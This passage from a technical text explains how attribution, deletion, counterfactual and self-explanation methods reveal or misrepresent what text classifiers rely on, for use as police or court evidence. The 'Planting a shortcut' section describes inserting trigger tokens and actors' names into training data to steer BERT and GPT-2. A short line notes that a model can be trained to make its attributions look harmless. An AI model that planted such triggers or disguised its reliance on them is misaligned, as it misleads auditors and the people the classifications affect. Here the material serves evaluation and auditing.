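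Redundant words cause the opposite problem. Suppose either word is enough for another classifier, which gives a score of 0.85 for "sleep" alone, 0.75 for "tonight" alone and 0.85 for both. Deleting "sleep" lowers the score by only 0.10, and deleting "tonight" doesn't change it. Someone who read these results would look elsewhere in the message for the reason for the score, although deleting both words lowers it to 0.05. Threats often repeat the same point, so this case is probably common. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem inside the network, where removing either of two attention heads that do the same job changes little.

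Deleting words also leaves ungrammatical sentences, such as "He goes to tonight." These are unlike the sentences in the training data, so part of the change in score may come from the broken grammar.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP reduces the problem of redundant words by deleting words in groups. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the words and the payoff is the score. Each word's value is the average amount it adds when the words enter the message one after another, over all possible orders:

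φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of words that doesn't include word *i*. Here |S| is the number of words in *S*, *n* is the number of words in the message, and *v(S)* is the score when only the words in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the message's words in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*.

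Two words can be added in two orders. In the first classifier above, "sleep" adds 0.15 if it enters first and 0.75 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. For "tonight" the amounts are 0.05 and 0.65, and the value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the full score and the score with neither word. This property makes Shapley values attractive for dividing a score among words, since no part of the difference is left out or counted twice.

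The books balance, but they don't show where the money came from. Three quite different classifiers can have the same Shapley values:

| What the score rests on | Neither word | "sleep" alone | "tonight" alone | Both | Shapley values | Drops on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The combination | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.75 and 0.65 |
| Each word separately | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.45 and 0.35 |
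| Either word | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.10 and 0.00 |

The difference would matter in an investigation because the third classifier flags every message that contains "sleep", including those about tired children, while the first reacts strongly only to the pair. A person who saw only 0.45 and 0.35 could not tell which of the three classifiers the police were using. The four scores in each row would identify it. These are easy to obtain for two words, but a message of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 subsets to score.

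Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for long texts because there are too many subsets of words to score. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) lists the usual approximations. KernelSHAP scores a sample of subsets and estimates the values by weighted regression, while DeepSHAP passes contributions backwards through the network.

These methods also require a decision about what it means for a word to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe two main approaches in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods. The first fills the gaps with reference values, such as a blank token or words from other messages, which produces texts nobody would write. The second averages over realistic inputs that share the words still present. It can give credit to a word the classifier doesn't use because that word tends to occur alongside one it does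 use. The two approaches agree only if the features are independent, and the words of a sentence aren't.

### LIME

LIME also deletes words in groups, but it then fits a small, readable model to the results. It produces perhaps a thousand versions of the message with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The model has one coefficient per word, and these coefficients are the explanation. In effect, LIME replaces the network with the word-count classifier from the previous section, but only for texts close to that one message.

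A setting controls the size of the neighbourhood. The example where the score depends on the combination has only four versions of the message. If all four count equally, the best-fitting coefficients are 0.45 for "sleep" and 0.35 for "tonight", the same as the Shapley values. If each missing word halves a version's weight, the coefficients become 0.55 and 0.45. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach 0.75 and 0.65, the drops in score when each word is deleted. All of these are correct outputs of the method for the same classifier.

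A linear model has no term for a combination of words, so none of these settings reveals the pair. But the errors in LIME's fitted model are a sign of the problem. With equal weights, the model is off by 0.15 on each of the four versions, and it predicts a score of −0.10 for the message with neither word. If an expert reports the size of these errors next to the coefficients, the other side has a chance to see that the linear model doesn't fit, which a highlighted message alone wouldn't show.

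### Gradients and the choice of baseline

Gradient methods leave the text intact and use the derivative of the classifier's score, which is how fast the score would change if an input number changed very slightly. Training also uses such derivatives, so the software can already compute them for all tokens in one backward pass. Each token has several hundred derivatives, one for each number in its vector. To get one number per token, people either take the length of the vector of derivatives or multiply each derivative by its input number and add up the products. The second method, called gradient × input, gives a result that can be positive or negative.

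A derivative has a weakness: it measures only the effect of very small changes. The curve that turns *z* into a score has a slope of score × (1 − score), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but about 0.001 at 0.999. When a message's score is close to 0 or 1, every word therefore seems to have almost no influence. Experts can avoid this problem by explaining *z* instead of the score, but the same flattening happens inside the network. If "sleep" has already pushed an internal unit to its limit, a small change to "tonight" has no effect on that unit.

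Integrated gradients is a method designed to deal with this. It adds up the derivatives along a path from a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing here", to the real message:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here *x* is the message as the network receives it, *x′* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the message). In practice, a program evaluates the derivative at a few dozen or a few hundred points and averages the values. It then adds up the results for all the numbers that represent one token.

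The two-word example works here as well if one pretends that a word can be partly present. Let *p* and *q* be the amounts of "sleep" and "tonight", each between 0 and 1. The formula

f = 0.05 + 0.15p + 0.05q + 0.60pq

gives the right score in all four cases. At the full message, where *p* and *q* are both 1, the derivatives are 0.75 and 0.65, the same as the drops on deletion. Along the straight path from nothing to the message, the derivative for "sleep" is 0.15 + 0.60α. Its average is 0.45, and for "tonight" the average is 0.35. Integrated gradients therefore reproduces the Shapley values in this case and hides the combination just as well. A real network won't follow such a tidy formula between the end points. Its inputs halfway along the path are vectors that correspond to no word at all, and training never taught the network what to do with them.

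Like Shapley values, integrated gradients add up to the difference between the score of the message and the score of the baseline. So every number in the list depends on the baseline, and text has no obvious one. Common choices are a vector of zeros, the padding token that fills out short texts, and the average of many inputs. Suppose an expert instead uses as the baseline an ordinary message from the same chat that already contains "tonight". "Tonight" then gets 0, because it is the same in both messages, and "sleep" gets 0.75. This list is no less correct than the earlier one of 0.45 and 0.35, but it explains why the message scored higher than another message about tonight rather than why it scored higher than an empty one.

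For a disputed police lead, ordinary messages are arguably the better baseline, since the dispute is usually about why officers opened this message and not the others in the chat. The analyst has to choose the baseline deliberately and disclose it. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to such choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

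Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is the method that Bogaert and colleagues used on their 200 models. It starts with the output and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the tokens. Each unit divides what it has received among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they put in:

R_i = Σ_j [ a_i · w_ij / (Σ_k a_k · w_kj + ε) ] · R_j

Here *R_j* is the relevance of unit *j* in the higher layer, *a_i* is the activity of unit *i* below it, *w_ij* is the weight between them, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays nearly the same from layer to layer, and computing the scores takes only one backward pass.

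The rule becomes unstable when contributions cancel. If the two units contribute 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and without ε they would receive 30 times and −29 times the relevance that arrived. A larger ε makes the rule more stable but loses some of the relevance.

Attention is harder for LRP to handle because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the words. The method therefore needs a rule for dividing the credit for a product between its factors. One option is to give each factor half, but the result can then depend on how a programmer wrote the calculation. If the network computes a × b × c as (a × b) × c, then *c* gets half of the relevance, and *a* and *b* get a quarter each. If it computes a × (b × c), *a* gets half, although the two calculations always give the same output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) investigates whether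 a widely used LRP rule has this defect. It also examines the alternative of sending all the relevance to the value vectors, which avoids the division but gives no credit to a word whose only effect was to steer attention towards "sleep".

### Why the methods disagree

The Dutch National Police helped fund *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), which measured disagreement between LIME, integrated gradients, a related method called DeepLIFT, and two versions of SHAP on 500 texts from each of five datasets. The study ranked the tokens of every text by importance under each method and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation. The average tau between methods was 0.43 for a recurrent network and 0.11 for the transformer DistilBERT. If there are no ties, this means that two methods put about 71% of token pairs in the same order for the recurrent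 network and about 55% for DistilBERT, compared with 50% expected from random ordering.

The contrast was largest for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. On sentences from film reviews, their correlation was 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.05 for the transformer.

Neely and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that the methods are bad. Most words in a text hardly affect the classifier's output, so their order is close to arbitrary, and several rankings may be equally faithful summaries of a complicated network. The correlation covers the whole list and could be low even when two methods agree on the top word. Still, a lawyer today is likely to encounter a transformer, and another respectable method would probably put the fifth or tenth word on such a list in a different position.

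Part of the disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a message scores 0.05 once "sleep", "disappear" and "tonight" are removed. Restoring "sleep", "disappear" or both adds 0.50, and restoring "tonight" always adds 0.20. In the full message, deleting "tonight" lowers the score by 0.20, while deleting either of the other words alone changes nothing, so "tonight" is the most important word by deletion. It is the least important by Shapley values, which give it 0.20 and each of the others 0.25. Both rankings are right about the classifier, but anyone who reads them simply as "importance" will think that one must be wrong.

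Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for biases of the methods' own. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with randomly assigned labels. The models had nothing to learn and performed at chance level, so over a thousand test sequences the top-ranked token should have appeared about equally often in every position. Plain gradients instead heavily favoured certain positions, which in ModernBERT were at the beginning of the sequence. On a scale where 0 is an even spread and 1 is the greatest possible distance from it, plain gradients scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT on the full stops and commas, while integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16.

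An explanation method can produce a regular-looking pattern from a classifier that has learned nothing. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose preferred positions differed most from those of the other methods was also the furthest from an even spread. Kamp and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when the models had learned a real task, recognising statements about causes. In texts without such statements, the methods highlighted more punctuation and function words, which fits the problem with absent words described in the previous section. An expert therefore has some reason to distrust a list that differs from all the others, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a list is right, because methods can share a mistake.

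These methods can fail even on a four-word text. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, show that a leading method for transformers misses the word "slow" in the review "It is very slow.", which the model had correctly classified as negative. Their own method, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on texts of other classes, gives "slow" the highest score. Methods also disagree on the kind of text investigators handle. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) applies LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients to one phishing classifier and reports that they differ in how many words they pick out and in which words they share.

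Even a faithful attribution can mislead a reader who takes it as information about threats rather than about the classifier. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) warns that gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give credit to suppressors, features that have no statistical connection with the category but help the model correct another feature. For example, long messages contain more signal words by chance, so a good classifier might lower its threat score for longer messages even if length is unrelated to whether a message is a threat. Length then gets a negative attribution, and a reader could wrongly conclude that threats tend to be short.

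Because these methods can give different lists of important words, a party to a dispute can run six of them and present only the list that suits its case. No single list will look wrong. Whoever builds the model can also train it so that the attributions look harmless while its scores hardly change.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

More computing power or better sampling would remove some of these problems but not all. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit for a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Their result concerns a single fixed model, unlike Caraker and colleagues' theorem, which concerned rankings that should hold for many possible models.

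The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output minus its baseline output. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate part for each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own part alone. The inventors of these methods advertised both properties as virtues. The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

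A user may want to use the attributions to choose between two statements about the model, for example that slightly increasing some feature would raise the score or that it would lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no rule for making this choice beats random guessing. A user who follows a rule and correctly chooses the first statement in 80% of the cases where it is true can also wrongly choose it in 80% of the cases where it is false. Choosing it at random 80% of the time, without looking at the model, would work as well.

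An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the number of times "sleep" occurs in a message, with a baseline of zero. The classifier gives 0.05 to a message without the word and 0.85 to the disputed message, which contains it twice. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.80. But a third "sleep" might raise the score to 0.95 in one model and lower it to 0.40 in another, perhaps because only parents complaining about babies use the word that often. The attribution is 0.80 in both, so nobody can use it to tell which model they have. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because when a model adds up a separate part for each feature, the same reasoning applies to each one.

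The result covers common reasons for wanting an explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues name three of them: describing how a model behaves around an input, finding features it shouldn't be using, and advising people what to change to get a different decision. A defence expert looking for a shortcut in a model is doing the second of these.

However, this worst-case result proves only that attributions can fail entirely, not how often they do for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on tabular data and images, where the methods often did little better than random guessing. They did not test text. The theorems also don't cover plain gradients or single deletions, because these methods do not satisfy completeness, but this alone is not a reason to prefer them.

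These methods still have several uses. A gradient by definition gives the correct effect of a sufficiently small change, though replacing one word with another is not a small change. For a linear model, the attributions do reveal the model's behaviour, because a coefficient has the same effect everywhere. This applies to the logistic regression in the previous section when one explains its *z*. SHAP values or integrated gradients can also help investigators choose which words to examine more closely, as long as nobody treats the attributions themselves as findings.

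Bilodeau and colleagues advise choosing a concrete question and running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many elaborate attribution methods. To find out whether officers would have opened the message without the word "tonight", an expert can remove the word, rerun the model and compare the new score with the threshold, without calculating any attributions. In the example, the new score is 0.20.

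## Testing an explanation by altering the text

Researchers also remove words to evaluate a whole explanation. If the highlighted words drove the score, the score should fall when they are removed and stay about the same when only they are left.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let *x* be the message, *f* the classifier's score and *r* the highlighted words. The two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

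sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

According to the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The term "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means that the highlighted words are sufficient.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each reveal a mistake that the other misses. One of the invented classifiers in the previous section gave 0.85 to a message with both "sleep" and "tonight", 0.20 with only "sleep", 0.10 with only "tonight" and 0.05 with neither. An explanation that highlights only "sleep" has a comprehensiveness of 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, which looks good, but a poor sufficiency of 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. Highlighting both words gives a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0. For the classifier that needed only one of the two words, highlighting "sleep" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness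 of only 0.10, because "tonight" keeps the score high.

An explanation could score well simply by highlighting the entire message, so researchers limit the number of words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) averages both measures over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the category changes instead of how far the score falls, alters the same number of words for every method, and adds a baseline that picks words at random. Anyone who quotes a published figure has to check how the measure was defined, because some researchers, such as Kamp and colleagues, swap the names of the two measures.

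### The trouble with cut-up texts

If an expert keeps only the 10% of words ranked highest in a 200-word email, the classifier receives twenty scattered words. Its training data contained no such texts, but it still returns a score. If most of the very short messages in that data were threats, the classifier might give a high score to almost any fragment, and almost any highlighted words would look sufficient. Measuring comprehensiveness means removing the highlighted words, which can distort the score by breaking the grammar, just as single deletions do.

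*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it correctly predicts what happens when someone alters the text, and only if the model was trained on texts altered in that way. Explanations of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier fail the second condition, whichever words they highlight. A developer could meet it by masking random words during training, but an expert who retrained the classifier this way afterwards would be testing a different classifier from the one the police used.

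A method can also do well because it resembles the test. Han and colleagues deleted words from the most to the least important, and then in reverse. Their method, Contrast-CAT, beat the next-best methods by a factor of about 1.3 in both directions, measured by the average fall in the score. But Contrast-CAT produces many candidate explanations for each text, tries them in a deletion test, and averages the ones that do clearly better than the rest. Its success in another deletion test is therefore weak evidence that it would do well in a different kind of test.

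*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares ten measures of faithfulness and notes that they often conflict. It proves that an explanation would be the best on all ten if its numbers, added up over any group of words, ranked the groups by the effect of deleting them. Such an explanation doesn't always exist, and the earlier example with three words has none. Deleting "tonight" lowered the score by 0.20 and deleting "disappear" changed nothing, so "tonight" needs the larger number. But deleting "sleep" and "disappear" together lowered the score by 0.50, while deleting "sleep" and "tonight" together lowered it by 0.20, so "disappear" needs the larger number.

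### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a simpler distortion in a softer version of the two measures. Other researchers had designed this version to avoid cut-up texts. It keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, a number from 0 to 1, and replaces the vectors of the other words with zeros. It therefore keeps more of the text when an explanation method assigns high scores.

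The effect was large when Meta's language model Llama classified film reviews. Random importance scores kept 80 words on average, while attention and four gradient-type methods kept between 17 and 21. The random scores then got 0.132 for sufficiency (in this version, higher is better), and all six established methods in the comparison scored lower, between 0.032 and 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score *s_i* to a power α, which they choose separately for each method so that

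(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

Here *m* is the number of words and π is the average share of words to keep. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half of the words on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keeps a little over a third without changing how the words rank. The researchers repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the whole curve.

With this correction, random scores ranked last for sufficiency with both language models tested, averaged over five datasets. For comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight real methods with Llama and two with Mistral. In the sufficiency test on short film-review sentences, most methods did better than random only when at least half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need that much context or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, this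 is a problem for anyone who shows a court five highlighted words, because the methods had no clear advantage over chance when so little text was left. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that the correction doesn't make the altered inputs natural.

### Planting a shortcut

A researcher who already knows what a classifier relies on can check whether an explanation identifies it. Words that human readers have marked as evidence don't show what the classifier relies on. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model, and a test of faithfulness requires the latter. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend planted shortcuts.

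In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed the procedure. They copied some of the training texts, inserted invented tokens into the copies, and labeled the copies according to those tokens. They trained one model on the original texts plus the copies and another on the original texts only, then tested both on texts whose label depended entirely on the inserted tokens. The first model was right almost 100% of the time and the second 50%, so the first must have been using the tokens. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In the harder versions, the label depended on two tokens together or on their order.

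The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method put at the top of its list for BERT, as a range over three datasets.

| Method | One planted token | Two planted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the vector | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token as baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
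| Integrated gradients, padding token as baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.14–0.47 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The methods in the top two rows use the same derivatives and differ only in how they reduce several hundred numbers per token to one. An expert who writes only "we used gradients" therefore leaves out an essential detail. LIME was nearly perfect when the shortcut was one token but missed up to two fifths of the planted tokens when it needed two. The ranking of methods also doesn't carry over to other networks. On an older recurrent network, gradient × input found all the one-token shortcuts, while the length of the gradient found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

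Invented tokens that always predict the label are an extreme case. Eshuijs and colleagues used a rarer shortcut, actors' names, which they put into only 0.3% of their 24,862 training reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The model, GPT-2, classified 84% of positive test reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced them. For negative reviews, the "positive" actor's name lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with the misleading name.

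Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether explanations gave the planted names higher scores than random names. LIME and their own new method, which takes its scores from the attention heads involved, separated the two better than integrated gradients did. Their method runs the network once per text, while LIME ran it 3,000 times. However, they designed their method after seeing how this model processed this kind of shortcut, and they say it may not work as well on others.

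Missing cues are harder to find than present ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a test of SHAP on patterns of activity inside a network, using 100 pairs of texts that differ by one edit. When the edit inserted a cue, SHAP ranked an affected pattern above a random one about 79% of the time. When the edit removed a cue, SHAP did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This fits the earlier finding that explanations become unstable when a category depends on the absence of a word.

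Nobody plants a real shortcut, so an expert has to look for candidates. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to screen them before running more demanding tests. It uses texts that contain the cue but whose correct label contradicts it, and counts how often the classifier follows the cue anyway. Suppose a gang member's nickname occurs in 200 harmless messages and the classifier flags 30 of them, or 15%, compared with 2% of harmless messages without the nickname. That gap is very unlikely to be chance, and it would justify altering the messages to see whether the nickname is the cause. The screening needs correctly labelled messages, which the police usually have and the defence usually doesn't.

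### The LegalBERT study

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested whether measures of explanation quality, even if hard to interpret, correlate with something a court cares about, such as equal treatment. It used LegalBERT, the version of BERT for legal text, and 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, 9,000 of them for training. The model had to predict from the facts of a case which of ten articles of law the applicant said the state had violated. About 80% of the training documents were too long for the model, so it read only their first and last 256 tokens.

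The researchers tried to make the model fairer by adding a penalty during training. The penalty draws on a theory from social psychology that stereotypes of groups vary mainly in warmth and competence. It pushes apart the model's vectors for 38 pairs of opposites that express these qualities. The researchers trained the model under four conditions, using the same five random seeds for each: no penalty, the penalty with these pairs, the penalty with the same words paired at random, and the penalty with demographic pairs such as "man" and "woman".

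The researchers measured unfairness mainly by comparing documents that contain certain keywords for gender or ethnicity with documents that don't. The gap is the difference in how often the model predicts a given article for the two groups, averaged over the seven articles with enough cases. To measure sufficiency, they kept the top tokens according to SHAP and masked the rest. The table shows averages over the five seeds. Each penalty has its own baseline because the researchers trained the baselines separately.

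| Measure | Baseline | Stereotype pairs | Baseline | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (macro F1, higher is better) | 0.670 | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.657 |
| Gender gap (lower is better) | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Ethnicity gap (lower is better) | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Sufficiency, top 5% of tokens (lower is better) | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.123 | 0.162 |

The changes in accuracy and the gaps were no larger than the variation between seeds. Sufficiency got worse in all five seeds, whether the researchers kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the tokens, and integrated gradients showed a change in the same direction. Comprehensiveness hardly changed. Random pairs had the same effect as the stereotype pairs, so the content of the pairs was not the cause. The demographic pairs didn't reduce the gender gap either.

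The result again depended on the seed. The stereotype penalty seemed to improve accuracy by 0.014 with one seed, but it lowered accuracy with the other four. If the researchers had stopped after one run, they could have reported a benefit that doesn't exist.

Someone who monitored only the explanations would have seen a clear and repeatable change and might have wrongly concluded that the model had become less fair, or that the penalty was working. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be measured directly, which seems right. But because none of their penalties changed fairness, they couldn't test whether the explanations would reflect a real improvement. Their groups are also rough. The gender keywords appear in 931 of the 1,000 test documents, and a word like "Roma" may appear because the case is about discrimination, not because the applicant is Roma.

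The sufficiency figures look odd. Keeping 1% of 512 tokens leaves about five, and keeping 10% leaves about fifty. The baseline model's sufficiency was 0.129 with five tokens and 0.128 with fifty, so ten times as much text made almost no difference. With the stereotype penalty, sufficiency worsened from 0.160 to 0.180 as more tokens were kept. If the score measured how well the top words support the prediction, keeping more of them should have improved it. Much of the score may instead reflect how the model reacts to an almost blank document, and the researchers accept that masking could explain some of their result.

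### Can explanations help an auditor find bias?

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result for individual predictions in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They studied hate-speech classifiers, using comments that mention a race, gender or religion. In each comment, they replaced the words for one group with words for another and recorded how much the classifier's output changed. They then checked whether explanations of the original comments gave large scores to the group words where the swap had changed the output most.

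With BERT and race, the correlation was 0.66 for the method that masks one word at a time and ignores whether the score rises or falls, 0.62 for plain attention weights, and 0.21 for KernelSHAP. With Qwen3-4B, a general language model that the researchers prompted, the best methods reached 0.32 and KernelSHAP reached 0.02. So explanations can point an auditor to suspicious predictions, but much less reliably for the prompted model.

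High faithfulness scores did not identify the useful methods. The one-word method with the correlation of 0.66 had almost the lowest comprehensiveness on BERT, because comprehensiveness depends on the ranking of all the words, and ignoring direction moves to the top words that lower the classifier's score. An auditor looking for bias needs to know only how large the number on the group word is.

The explanations also failed to show which of several models was the fairest. Swapping the group words in a few hundred comments and measuring how much each model's output changed worked better and usually took less computation, and it ranked the prompted classifiers perfectly.

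In a small experiment, six annotators looked at explanations for 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the measured effect of the swap for the best explanation method and −0.08 for the worst. The correlation was only 0.12 for the explanations they found easiest to read. The annotators always saw an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have judged bias from the comment and prediction alone.

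### Searching for the smallest edit that changes the result

Counterfactual search starts from the result and looks for the smallest change to the text that would reverse it. A program proposes edited versions of the message, runs the classifier on each, keeps those that fall on the other side of the threshold, and picks the one closest to the original. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures closeness as

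closeness = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

Replacing one of the five words in "He goes to sleep tonight" gives a score of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Changing the sentence to "I go to sleep tonight" replaces two words and gives 0.6. Unlike the attribution methods, the search works even on a prompted classifier that returns only "yes" or "no". The edited messages can also be ordinary sentences, which avoids most of the problems with cut-up texts.

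Many current programs use a language model to write the edits. *iFlip* (2026) describes one that revises its edits over several rounds of feedback, and compares it with asking a language model for a minimal edit. Such programs find small edits but aren't guaranteed to find the smallest. For a short message, an expert can partly check whether a smaller edit exists by having a computer try every edit that replaces, inserts or deletes a single token. A five-token message and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow about 330,000 such edits, but replacing two tokens allows about nine billion.

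If a search shows that the classifier flags "He goes to sleep tonight" but not "He goes to work tonight", then the word "sleep" made the difference between those two messages. Anyone with access to the same version of the classifier can repeat the two runs without choosing a baseline or accepting a theory of what makes a word important.

The meaning of this fact is less certain. Suppose the result also changes after either of two equally small edits, replacing "tonight" with "early" or "He" with "Grandpa". A prosecutor could present the edit involving "sleep" as evidence that the classifier understood a euphemism, while the defence could present the edit to "He" as evidence that it reacts to who is mentioned. Both would be telling the truth about the classifier, and neither edit would show that the other was irrelevant. The search also can't show whether "sleep" is a shortcut.

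An expert can make selective reporting harder by stating how many edits reversed the classification as well as which ones. If 25,000 of the 30,000 possible replacements for "sleep" reverse it but only 40 of those for "tonight" do, the classification depends more on "sleep". The expert can also report how far the score changed. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 crosses a threshold of 0.5 just as a fall from 0.93 to 0.10 does, but it is much weaker evidence that the word matters. If no single edit reverses the classification, the message may contain redundant cues.

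### Swapping names and dialects

An expert who suspects an improper ground can make the same edit in many messages instead of searching for any edit that changes the result. To test for ethnic bias, the expert replaces the names in a large set of messages with names common in another group and changes nothing else. If the classifier ignores the names, about as many messages should cross the threshold as before. The expert should also swap names within the same group, because a rare name or one that splits into more tokens can change a score for reasons unrelated to ethnicity.

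Altering the text can reveal a problem that the model's accuracy on the original text does not show. In the experiment with the actors, the model was 77% accurate with the original names, but changing only the name lowered its accuracy by 33 percentage points on average.

A classifier can pass this test and still be unfair in other ways. One remedy Wang and colleagues tried was adding copies of the training comments with the group words swapped. For BERT and race, this cut the average effect of a swap from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But on comments containing those words, the measured disparity between the groups in missed hate speech rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the disparity in false alarms rose from 0.5 to 5.9. A police force that reports only a name-swap test could miss this, so it also needs to compare error rates between groups.

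The swapped words must also be ones that should not affect the classification. Wang and colleagues left out comments with slurs, because a slur is reasonable evidence of hate speech. In a human rights case about discrimination against Roma, replacing "Roma" changes the legal question. Even a name can be a legitimate basis for classifying a message as a threat if it belongs to someone a gang has already tried to kill.

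Dialect is harder to swap than a name. Rewriting a message from standard Dutch into street slang changes several words, and often the spelling, length and tone. The rewritten message may sound more aggressive to people who don't speak that way, so speakers of the dialect have to confirm that both versions mean the same thing. If the scores differ across many such pairs, the classifier treats the two ways of speaking differently. The expert then has to change the dialect's features one at a time to find out which is responsible. Testing for this difference matters most when the training data came from gangs that share a way of speaking, because the classifier may flag harmless messages from other people who speak like them.

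## Reasons that language models write for their own classifications

Altering a text and rerunning the classifier requires an expert and some time. With a prompted classifier, an officer can also ask for a reason. Given "He goes to sleep tonight", a language model might answer "yes" and add that "goes to sleep" is a common euphemism for killing. Researchers call this a self-explanation. It takes almost no effort to produce, anyone can read it, and unlike highlighted words, it can mention something that is missing from a document.

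But the reason is one more output of the same network, and it needs explaining as much as the label does.

### The order of label and reason

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random, and adds it to the text from which the model computes the next. The model writes both the label and the reason this way, so whichever comes first can affect the other.

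Suppose the label comes first. For a message *x*, a label *y* and a reason *r*, the probability of the whole output is

P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) · P(r | x, y)

The first factor doesn't contain *r*, so the reason cannot have influenced the label. The second factor is high for text that usually follows such a message and label. Attention gives the model access to the positions where it computed the label, so the reason may draw on that computation. But a good guess at what a person would write after "yes" would be just as probable. An expert can test this by replacing the "yes" with "no" and letting the model continue. If the model then writes just as fluently that the message describes somebody's bedtime, the fluency of the first reason was no evidence of its accuracy.

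Developers often ask for the reason first, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting, because it tends to improve accuracy. The reason can then affect the label, which creates a different problem. Suppose half of the reasons that the model might write for this message discuss the euphemism and half discuss a child's bedtime, and that it answers "yes" with a probability of 0.95 after the first kind and 0.05 after the second (all invented numbers). Over many runs, the probability of "yes" is

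0.5 · 0.95 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.50

A single run gives one reason and one nearly certain label. A case file containing the euphemism and a score of 0.95 would look convincing, although a second run might have produced the opposite result. If the program always picks the most probable token, the output is repeatable, but the other half of the possible reasons never appears.

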